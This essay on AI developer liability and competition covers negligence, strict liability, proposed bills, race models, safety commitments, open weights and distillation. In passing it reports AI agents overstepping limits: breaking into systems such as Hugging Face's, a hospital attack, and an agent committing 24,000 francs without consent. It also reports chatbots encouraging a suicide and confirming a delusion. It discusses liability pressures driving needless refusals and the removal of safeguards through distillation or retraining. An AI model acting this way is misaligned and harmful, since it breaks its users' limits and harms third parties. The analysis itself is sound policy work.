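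The formula is more useful for cheap precautions. Dividing *B* by *L* gives the smallest fall in probability that would justify the expense. Against a $1 billion loss, monitoring that costs $100,000 a year is worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of that loss by at least 1 in 10,000. OpenAI had already built its monitors, so running them on a few more tests probably would have cost little. It's hard to imagine an honest estimate of the risk that would have justified leaving them off.

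The burden also includes whatever the public gives up. If a precaution delays a model that would have helped doctors, the delay counts as part of *B*, and its effect is at least as hard to estimate as the risk. Juries rarely do this arithmetic. Under California's standard negligence instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted.

### When every laboratory cuts the same corner

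A jury that can't weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent may look instead at what other companies do. Courts treat a company's failure to follow its industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. But a company can still be negligent even if it does what everyone else in its industry does.

Hand had settled that point in an earlier case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 a gale off the New Jersey coast sank two coal barges. The tugs towing them, including the *T.J. Hooper*, had no working radio receivers and missed the forecasts that sent other tugs to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Hand still held the tugs' owners liable, reasoning that a whole trade can be slow to adopt a useful device and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

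OpenAI has responded to California's lawsuit by arguing that the state singled out one company for a problem every major lab has found. This is the tug owners' defence, and it wouldn't be enough by itself. It is still some evidence for OpenAI, because a danger that several rich, competing companies all missed may not have been obvious. The argument is much weaker for anything that happened after July 2026, when OpenAI's announcement put the whole industry on notice.

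A victim may still find it harder to use the *T.J. Hooper* rule against an AI company than against a tug owner. Radios were cheap and already on sale, and some tugs carried them. If no AI company takes a precaution, the victim has to persuade a jury that it would have worked, and will probably need help from experts, many of whom work for the companies. If one company does take it, the victim may never find out, because companies often keep their testing methods secret.

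The industry has not agreed on what careful developers should do, but *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard. Developers would have to build agents that check the limits they have been given, show how reliable their information is, confirm important steps with the user and keep a log. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. Asking him to confirm first would have taken almost no effort. A confirmation step would have helped less at Hugging Face, where OpenAI had set the agents a hard task and left them to run for days.

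### Should a careful developer pay anyway?

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply this rule to a short list of "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Porcaro thinks advanced AI belongs on the list. Blasting sometimes throws debris unexpectedly however careful the crew is, and AI companies admit that their safeguards are imperfect. Courts would no longer need to work out from the latest research what a careful company would have done. Porcaro concedes that the rule has traditionally covered physical harm, so judges would have to extend it to cover data theft. Courts are also reluctant to add to the list, and they usually don't apply the rule to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control.

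Weil starts from the fact that courts in negligence cases usually ask whether someone did a thing carefully, and seldom whether they should have done it at all. For example, a truck driver who chooses a much longer route because it is prettier puts more pedestrians at risk, but no judge would let a jury call the detour negligent. If he had to pay for every accident, he would take the longer route only when the view was worth the extra danger. Similarly, a developer could take every known precaution and still release a model that does harm in ways that science can't yet predict or prevent. Weil argues that a court would then be unable to identify a precaution the developer had failed to take. Strict liability would make the developer weigh the remaining risk for itself.

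Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows is too harmful for anyone to use. Lord Reid said in a 1951 British case about a stray cricket ball that people shouldn't play cricket on a ground if they can't do so without substantial risk to others. Ramakrishnan found no AI company that had argued in its defence that its model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. A company that did so would risk punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish outrageous conduct.

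He is right that the law allows such a finding. But as he admits, judges sometimes refuse to let juries decide whether a whole activity was unreasonable. He predicts that judges would be less lenient towards AI than towards driving, but courts have hardly begun to hear such cases.

Ramakrishnan's better argument against a general rule of strict liability concerns misuse. If a model taught programming so well that a complete beginner learned enough to rob a crypto wallet, the rule would make the developer pay for the theft, even though the model had only taught programming. The rule would also affect how freely a developer lets its model answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever somebody uses an answer to harm themselves, but gets only a small part of the benefit from answering, it has good reason to make the model refuse, even though everyone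 who asked for an ordinary reason would lose out.

Weil would deal with this by subsidising the useful kinds of AI development. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't affect the decision about medicine. The developer would still make the model refuse, because each answer would carry the same risk of a lawsuit. Only a subsidy for particular answers to particular questions would help, and no government could run one.

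A narrower rule would cover only abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens, but someone would have to decide which abilities qualify. Running a cyberattack on a power grid without human help presumably does, but it is less clear whether finding a weakness in complicated code does, or in simple code. Ramakrishnan sees no way to decide except by asking how much danger each ability adds and what justifies releasing it, which is already the test in negligence law.

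The two sides are closer on malfunctions than on misuse. If a model breaks into a bank on its own, Weil would make the developer pay, and Ramakrishnan would let the jury infer negligence from the break-in, so the developer would probably pay either way. The choice of rule matters much more in the hospital case, where an attacker used the model, because strict liability would compensate the patient's family even if the developer had not been negligent.

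### When the loss is larger than the company

A company can't pay out more than it has, so any damage beyond that point costs it nothing extra. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with assets of $5 billion, whose model might cause a $200 billion disaster. It can do nothing about the risk or buy one of three safety programmes. Under strict liability, the figures work out like this:

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected damage | What the developer expects to pay in damages | Developer's total |
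|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

The public would want the comprehensive programme because it prevents $800 million more in expected damage than the advanced one and costs only $150 million more. The developer's cheapest choice, however, is the basic programme.

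Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here because a company that takes enough care pays no damages. If courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable, it costs the developer only $50 million, less than the $60 million total for the basic one. But on these numbers, his argument fails for the comprehensive programme. If courts required that one, the developer would have to spend $200 million to escape liability, and it would do better to buy the basic programme, be negligent and risk bankruptcy.

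The largest developers are worth far more than $5 billion, so they face the problem only in bigger disasters. A small company that releases a powerful open-weight model faces it in much smaller disasters.

Weil proposes collecting some of the money early, through punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion tests its models in a way that has a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing a $2 million break-in, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The disaster's expected cost is $100 million a year. If it happened, the developer would pay at most $50 billion, which averages to $5 million a year, so it can ignore the other $95 million. To make up the difference, a court would have to add $950 million in punitive damages for each break-in.

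This would give a developer a strong reason to prevent minor incidents like those of 2026. But the award depends on the estimated chance of a disaster that has never happened, so the hundredfold disagreement over the Hand formula applies here too. American courts would also resist an award this large. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and this award is 475 times the compensation. Lawmakers could instead require developers to carry insurance, or threaten executives with prison, a threat that doesn't depend on the company's assets.

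### Is a model a product?

People hurt by a defective product can sue its manufacturer, and some courts and legislators want to treat AI models the same way. Much of product liability resembles negligence, although lawyers often describe it as strict. For a defect in design, many courts ask whether a safer design would have been worth its cost. The plaintiff has less to prove in some other cases, such as when a product is less safe than consumers can reasonably expect.

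American courts haven't settled whether software is a product. A California trial court held in 2023 that social media platforms are not products, but a Missouri appeals court decided in 2025 that the ride-hailing app Lyft is one. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the first major case about a chatbot built on a large language model, a federal court in Florida ruled in 2025 that the chatbot was a product. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive settles the question by expressly covering software.

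Even if every court followed the Florida ruling, it would do little to help Hugging Face, because product liability applies to things that a company sells or distributes, and OpenAI was testing its models internally. Product liability also doesn't cover a model stolen from a developer's servers, or perhaps one that a developer gives away for no commercial reason. Negligence law covers all of these cases, which may be Ramakrishnan's strongest reason for building on it.

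The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a bill for state legislatures to adopt. Its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. The bill might close part of the gap, because its definition of a "deployer" includes a company that uses a model for its own purposes. However, it leaves existing product law to decide whether a model is defective, and adds some factors for the court to consider. These include whether people could realistically have stopped the model in time, whether the testers had enough independence and access, and whether the developer tested again after making the model more capable.

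The bill follows *The T.J. Hooper* in providing that complying with industry practice, or even with regulations, doesn't by itself defeat a claim. A developer couldn't escape liability by showing that its model had acted autonomously, a defence that California has already restricted. Victims could collect the full amount from any company that helped cause the harm, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves. The bill would also cancel contracts that make other companies cover the developer's losses. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such terms can leave a small customer paying for a fault that only the developer could have fixed, though they can't bind a hospital that never signed them.

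### Lawsuits and bills in late 2026

The first large group of lawsuits concerned chatbots and their users. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable steps. A complaint filed in December 2025 alleges that ChatGPT confirmed a man's delusion that his mother was plotting against him, and that he then killed her. Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the *Garcia* case and four others. The break-ins of 2026 led to a different kind of lawsuit, including the one that California's attorney general filed in November.

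At a hearing on 30 September, US senators from both parties pushed for civil and criminal liability for those who make and use advanced models (Grande 2026, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired the hearing, argued that AI agents are products and that companies which build them recklessly should pay if they crash a hospital's emergency room. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan 2026) describes Hawley as pushing for strict liability, but the bill he announced with Chris Murphy, a Democrat, the day after the hearing would impose liability only where there is fault.

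Senators Hawley and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would extend the main federal law against hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, people who knowingly run an agent would be liable if it recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Murphy said the heads of AI companies could go to prison under the bill. Courts would still have to decide which safeguards are reasonable, but the bill would make prosecution easier. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that existing hacking laws may require proof of intent, which suits human criminals better than software. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability.

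The bill had not passed by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright described it. In 2025, Hawley had also introduced the AI LEAD Act with Dick Durbin, a Democrat, which would classify AI systems as products. President Trump and many Republicans, who fear that regulation would help China, oppose both bills. The day before the hearing, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding". According to Krishnan, Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could choose to stop being morally bound.

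### What must a developer reveal before anyone is hurt?

Liability law requires very little disclosure in advance. A developer may have to warn customers about dangers it knows or should know about, but a warning can describe what might go wrong without explaining how the model works. Under the Future of Life Institute's draft, developers would keep records of their tests and incidents for six years but wouldn't have to publish them. If a developer couldn't produce the records in a later lawsuit, the court could assume they were unfavourable.

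Much more can become public after someone is hurt and sues, because each side in a lawsuit can demand documents from the other. The complaints against OpenAI already contain claims that no company would publish about itself. The Raine family alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by one day, and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. But most lawsuits settle, often before a jury hears the evidence.

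The prospect of a lawsuit, like a duty to publish failures, can make developers less willing to look for danger. A company that tests thoroughly can show the results to a jury as proof of care, but the same results may prove that it knew about the risk and released the model anyway. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep logs that may connect the model to an attack. If it publishes the weights instead, victims will struggle to prove which model the attacker used, so the riskier kind of release can be legally safer for the developer. He argues that strict liability makes this worse because the developer no longer gets any credit for choosing the more careful option.

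For this reason Ramakrishnan doesn't think negligence law is enough, though he defends it at length. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check, before any harm occurs, that developers are properly investigating their models' risks.

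## Does competition weaken precautions, and do safety duties weaken competition?

Careful testing takes time and money, and a developer's rivals can use that time to get ahead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a company that delays a release for more tests and risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. Each company might then take less care than it would without rivals. Critics of regulation worry that safety rules burden small companies more than large ones, and so leave the public with fewer developers to choose from. Both worries could be justified.

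### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much care developers would take in a very simple race. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. The team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

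A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

If two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2 turn out to have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.2, how much care the winner takes depends on what the teams know.

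If neither team knows either team's capability, both choose complete safety. Each has an even chance of winning. A team that cut its safety from 1 to 0.99 could raise that chance to about 50.5%, but 1% of its wins would end in disaster. Its chance of winning without a disaster would be 0.505 × 0.99, slightly less than 0.5.

If each team knows only its own capability, *c*, then in equilibrium it chooses a safety level, *s*, of *c*/2. Weak teams take more risk because they would probably lose otherwise, and even a fairly strong team takes some risk in case its rival is stronger. The team with a capability of 1.6 chooses a safety level of 0.8 and wins, with a 20% chance of disaster.

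If both capabilities are public, the stronger team knows that its rival is only 0.4 behind. If it chose a safety of 0.7, for a score of 0.9, the weaker team could beat it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3. With enmity this high, the weaker team would rather win with about a 30% chance of avoiding disaster than lose. The stronger team is secure only if it cuts its safety to 0.4, the size of its lead. The weaker team would then have to drop every precaution to catch up, and it gains nothing from a win that is certain to end in disaster. So the stronger team wins, with a 60% chance of disaster.

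The formulas also give the average chance of disaster over all the capabilities that teams might have. With *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, it comes to:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk in the top row because each of five teams wins only a fifth of the time, so it expects to lose less from winning unsafely. The same cut in safety still adds just as much to its chance of winning. Extra teams also raise the risk in the bottom row, by making it more likely that another team is close behind the leader. However, if teams know only their own capabilities, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams can make the race safer because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win. Lower enmity always reduces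 the risk. At *e* = 0.5, the two-team figures fall to 0%, 19% and 23%.

Later work reaches the same conclusion about the number of competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

### When does knowing more make a race more dangerous?

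The result about information is awkward for anyone who wants developers to disclose more, but it depends on some strong assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues assume that one winner takes everything, and that teams choose their precautions once and can't respond when a rival changes course. Teams in the model learn about each other's capabilities, but Armstrong and colleagues don't consider what would happen if teams could also check each other's precautions.

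*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms that can respond to each other. They develop a technology until each decides to stop for good, and every further step risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Suppose another month of work would raise a firm's future profits by 3%. If that month brings a 2% chance of disaster, the firm continues. If the chance is 4%, it would rather stop, as long as its rival stops too. When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither continues far past the point where it would prefer that both stop, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and follow. When firms learn of each other's decisions slowly enough, both may continue until disaster is certain.

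Faster news about a rival doesn't always help either, because firms that only partly trust each other may each wait until the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) considers firms that can slow down and speed up again, and that can hide their newest capabilities until they release them. Hiding them makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

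What companies disclose probably matters a good deal. A leader that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry, and companies already advertise their capabilities with every release. Evidence that a rival has paused or kept its safeguards in place gives the leader a reason to slow down.

The firms in these two papers also care only about their own profits. In the example above, the firm accepts a 2% chance of catastrophe every month for 3% more profit, although the public would suffer most of the loss. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium if the risk is low enough, but a company and the public could easily disagree about what counts as low.

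### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. The company had committed to pausing development if the safeguards weren't ready, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but it removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone.

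Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an executive who said more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in the post announcing the change. Its tests had become hard to interpret. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. The US federal government had shown little interest in safety rules. And some of the safeguards, such as protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for any company to achieve alone.

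The race model partly supports the argument from competition. Suppose the stronger team in the example had promised never to let its safety level fall below 0.7. The weaker team could then win with a safety level just under 0.3, and the chance of disaster would be slightly over 70%, up from 60% without the promise. But the stronger team would have lost nothing by promising to stay at 0.4 or above. In this race, a unilateral promise raises the risk of disaster only if it requires more safety than the team's lead allows.

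Anthropic kept some commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. This is close to how the stronger team behaves when capabilities are public. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make such a case, it will delay until it can too. If one competitor finds a much better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly adopt, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

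None of these commitments requires a delay when a less careful rival is close behind, which is likely to be the usual situation. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says only a few months often separate the leading American companies. Anthropic (2026) clarified in an April revision that it can still choose to pause.

Critics think this reasoning makes the race worse. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development encourages every company to loosen its commitments further. In November 2026, just before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the same non-profit organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories, including the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, accuse the company of having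 "quietly weakened its safety pledges" while it races to build AI that improves itself.

"Quietly" is unfair, since Anthropic published the new policy and its reasons. But the critics have a stronger point about timing. Anthropic gave up the promise even though it conceded that the situation it feared, in which it paused and less careful rivals overtook it, had not yet arisen. Rivals have little reason to hold back in return if a company can withdraw its promise as soon as keeping it looks likely to put it at a disadvantage.

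Other developers had already reserved a similar freedom. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind warned in its framework of February 2025 that it might follow its protocols only if others adopted similar ones. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), a panel reviewing nine companies for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The panel's members are known to worry about advanced AI, but anyone can check this finding against the published policies.

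It is harder to show that competition caused the changes, because a company that wants fewer constraints for any reason can use its rivals as an excuse. Still, some insiders do blame competition. Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026 after three years of doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, thinks both companies care more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety.

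### Does anyone reward a careful company?

Competition can also push companies to be more careful, if customers, investors or employees prefer a careful developer. Anthropic hoped for this effect, which it called a "race to the top", when it wrote its first policy. It reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies copied its filters against bioweapons.

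On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and move more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Six weeks is a substantial delay if the nearest competitor is only a few months behind. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the shares were up 8%. This suggests investors may not have minded, but one day's share price is weak evidence because it could have risen for other reasons. The delay also partly serves Anthropic's commercial interests, because the company will use the time to improve the security of its model weights, which a competitor might want to steal as much as terrorists would.

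The signatories of the November statement accuse Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, staff and the public. If they are right, such a reputation is worth money. Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), though with a grade of only C+, and four months later it raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). Safety work evidently hasn't ruined the company, though its success may have paid for the safety work rather than resulted from it.

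Outsiders reward the care they can see, and customers value mostly their own safety. A business will pay more for an agent that doesn't delete its files, but it has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from using the same model against a hospital. The *International AI Safety Report* describes this as a market failure, because many of the harms fall on third parties and may be hard to trace. Insurers could correct some of it by charging careful developers less, as they do with careful drivers, but there is very little public evidence that they do this for frontier developers.

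### Do safety duties protect the largest companies?

A rule that binds every competitor avoids the problem with unilateral promises. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider such a rule, but it is easy to add one to their model. Suppose a law required both teams in the example to keep their safety at 0.3 or above. The stronger team was already going to choose 0.4, but the law lets it go higher, because the weaker team's best possible score is now 0.9 and the stronger team can match that with a safety of 0.7. The chance of disaster falls from 60% to 30%, and the same team still wins.

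Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) similarly argues for enforceable minimum standards, with market rewards for companies that exceed them. The benefit of such standards depends on the law covering every competitor. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones, and an American statute wouldn't bind most of their developers.

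The main objection is that such rules favour companies that are already large. Some compliance costs stay much the same whatever a company's size. Suppose that writing a safety framework, running the required assessments and employing people to report to the state costs $5 million a year. That would be 10% of revenue for a company earning $50 million, but 0.01% for one earning $50 billion. Such costs might keep a start-up out of the market, and the established companies could then charge more and listen less to their customers.

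Legislators in California tried to prevent this with SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, which reserves the heaviest duties for large developers. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. A large company can't avoid SB 53's heaviest duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary, because affiliates' revenue counts. Smaller frontier developers still have some lighter duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents, but if they can afford to reach the law's computing threshold of 10^26 operations, they can probably afford to write the reports. Reaching the threshold takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs roughly $140 million, if a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

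The revenue threshold has a drawback, however, because a model's danger doesn't depend on how much its maker earns. A company with billions from investors and no product to sell could train a model as dangerous as any on the market and still avoid the heaviest duties. At the threshold, one more dollar of revenue also brings the full set of obligations, though lawmakers could soften this jump by phasing in the duties.

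Negligence law has no revenue threshold, but it has less need for one because the care it requires increases with the danger. A start-up with a weak model can therefore meet the standard at little cost. A small company that builds something very dangerous can't use its size as a defence, and there is no good reason why it should be able to.

The objection is more serious against some current proposals. Amodei wants mandatory testing by the government or licensed outsiders, evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, and regulators who can block a release or even a training run. A large developer can withstand a three-month wait for approval, but the same wait could put a start-up with only one product out of business. Anthropic does ask regulators, in a footnote to its policy, to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens.

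Large companies may want regulation because it would protect them. The November statement accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", while Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that the Center for AI Safety accuses it of trying to weaken AI bills in California and New York. A company that saw those bills mainly as a barrier to its competitors would have wanted them stronger, though it might favour rules that hurt competitors and oppose those that hurt itself. A rule can serve an incumbent's interests and still be worth having, so it is more useful to ask how much the rule burdens a new entrant and how much risk it removes.

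Armstrong and colleagues found that a race with fewer teams is usually less dangerous, and they suggest encouraging teams to merge. If they are right, a barrier to entry might make the race safer, even if it harmed customers. The barrier would also leave a few companies with a great deal of power, which is the main reason some people want developers to give their models away.

### Models that nobody can recall

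A developer can fix a fault for everyone at once, or switch the model off, only if the model stays on the developer's own servers. If the developer releases the weights, people keep their copies, and anyone with some skill can train the refusals out of them.

Reasonable care requires more testing before release when a model's weights will be public. Suppose a new model has a fault that lets criminals do $1 million of damage a month, and the developer discovers it a month after release. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can stop the damage at $1 million. If the weights are public and remain useful to criminals for three years, the total is $36 million. By the Hand formula, a test that would have caught the fault before release is worth 36 times as much for the open-weight developer. In practice the difference would be smaller, because victims improve their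 defences and old models become less useful. But an open-weight developer still has to take nearly all its precautions before release, and it should test the model as an attacker would use it, with the refusals removed.

A badly written duty could ban open release by accident. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, at first required developers to be able to shut a model down. Open-weight developers could not do that for copies on other people's computers, and legislators amended the bill to cover only the copies a developer controls. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement.

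The best argument for open release is that it limits the power of a few companies. If three or four companies run every capable model, they decide what everybody else may ask, what it costs and who loses access. They can change a model without telling its users, and a government can pressure them to do it. They may also misuse the models themselves. An open-weight release gives hospitals, universities and small countries a model that nobody can take away, and it lets independent researchers look for faults that the developer missed or hid. Mistral, a French company that releases open weights, told Axios that a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. The changes to pause commitments support Mistral's point, because companies that had asked for the public's trust rewrote their own promises without giving outsiders a say.

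After the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Mistral a failing grade and ranked it last for safety, the company argued that their approach penalises open models. Mistral may be right, but it also didn't answer the institute's survey, and the reviewers relied mostly on what companies had disclosed.

The best argument against open release is that it can't be undone. A closed developer that misjudges a model's dangers has some chance to correct the mistake, but an open-weight developer has to be right the first time, and Anthropic's trouble with its biology tests shows how uncertain these judgements are. Mistral says that businesses using its models can build in whatever controls they need. That is true of honest businesses, but criminals won't build in any. Open weights are also only a partial check on power. The largest companies keep much of their advantage because the weights don't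 come with the computing power to run millions of copies or train the next model.

Which argument is stronger depends on what the model can do. The case for openness is very weak for a model that could help an amateur start an epidemic, because giving everyone that ability doesn't protect anyone from the companies that already have it. The case is much stronger for a model that adds little to what criminals can already get, since releasing it does little harm and gives users real independence. For the many models between these extremes, a developer could keep the weights private for some months, watch how people misuse the model, warn those at risk and then release it. An open-weight developer would lose some customers because of the delay, but it wouldn't have to close its models permanently.

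## What could a competitor do with the information or access?

A developer that never releases its weights still reveals a lot through its publications, test results and product. Some of this could save a competitor years of work, while some is almost worthless to it. People judging whether the developer is careful also need some kinds of information much more than others.

### Nine kinds of information

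The trained weights are the most valuable. A rival with a copy and enough chips could run the model within days and then train it further for its own purposes, avoiding nearly all the expense of developing it. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, cites data from the research group Epoch AI suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic alone have spent $18 billion on computing power for research and development since 2024. People checking the model's safety rarely need a copy, because they can run it on the developer's own machines, perhaps with its safeguards switched off.

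A rival would take longer to exploit training methods and data sources, because it would still need chips and months of training. But a good method improves every model the rival builds afterwards. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, argues that details of its datasets are trade secrets. Outsiders can also use this information to check whether a developer rewarded its models for cheating or trained them on papers about dangerous viruses.

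A rival that learns which experiments failed can avoid repeating them. Suppose ten ways of fixing a training problem look equally promising, each costs $20 million to try, and only one works. A rival that tries them in random order will spend $110 million on average. If it learns that three of them fail, the average falls to $80 million, and if it learns which one works, it spends only $20 million. Most failed experiments reveal little about safety, unless what failed was a safeguard.

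Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This raw reasoning text is good training material for a rival, and it also helps people looking for misbehaviour. A competitor can also buy an account, measure the model's strengths and train its own model on the answers, but independent researchers need the same kind of account to find out which requests the model will carry out.

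Copying a developer's evaluation methods might save a rival a few weeks or months, but it wouldn't make the rival's model more capable. From the results, a rival would mostly learn how far ahead or behind it is. Developers have another reason to keep test questions private. Once the questions are on the web, later models may learn the answers in training, and a high score then means little. Outsiders still need to know roughly how a test works.

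An incident report gives rivals a free warning, as OpenAI's did for Anthropic. The full logs of the incident are more sensitive, since they may show how the developer built its agents. A safety framework reveals almost nothing a competitor could use, and Anthropic was pleased when its competitors adopted similar ones.

| Information | What a rival gains | How soon | How much an outsider needs it to judge safety |
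|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | The whole model | Days | Little, if the outsider can run the model |
| Training methods and data sources | Better models of its own | Months or years | Somewhat |
| Results of failed experiments | Fewer wasted attempts | Months | Little, except for failed safeguards |
| Raw reasoning text | Rich training material | Weeks or months | A lot |
| Ordinary use of the product | Training material and a target to beat | Weeks or months | A lot |
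| Evaluation methods | Ready-made tests | Weeks | A lot |
| Evaluation results | A measure of who is ahead | At once | Very much |
| Incident reports | A warning to check its own systems | At once | Very much |
| Safety framework | A template | At once | A lot, though it doesn't prove the developer follows it |

Nobody has measured most of these gains, so the order of neighbouring rows could easily be wrong. The overall pattern is still encouraging, because test results and incident reports matter most for judging safety and help a rival very little. Reasoning text and ordinary use, in the middle of the table, are harder cases because a rival can use both to build a better model.

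### How distillation works

A competitor with access to a model could distill it, which means training another model on its outputs. Engineers call the first model the teacher and the second the student. The competitor sends the teacher many prompts, such as programming problems, and saves the answers. It then adjusts the student's parameters until the student tends to produce similar answers to the same prompts. The competitor can also have the teacher grade the student's own attempts and use those grades to train the student.

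Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* describes a case from a Reuters investigation. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1 and used another OpenAI model to translate and process them into 10,750 examples in two languages. They then trained a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba on these examples. Developers also routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

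The student model learns skills that show in the teacher's answers, but it doesn't get the teacher's weights or code. These skills can extend to subjects the prompts didn't cover, because better reasoning helps with nearly everything. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the collected exchanges contained little about either.

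A competitor that distills a model doesn't get most of its safeguards. Some, such as account bans and filters, are outside the model, and *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) notes that distilled models often lose the original model's safety training too. The competitor could add its own safeguards, so a distilled model isn't necessarily unsafe.

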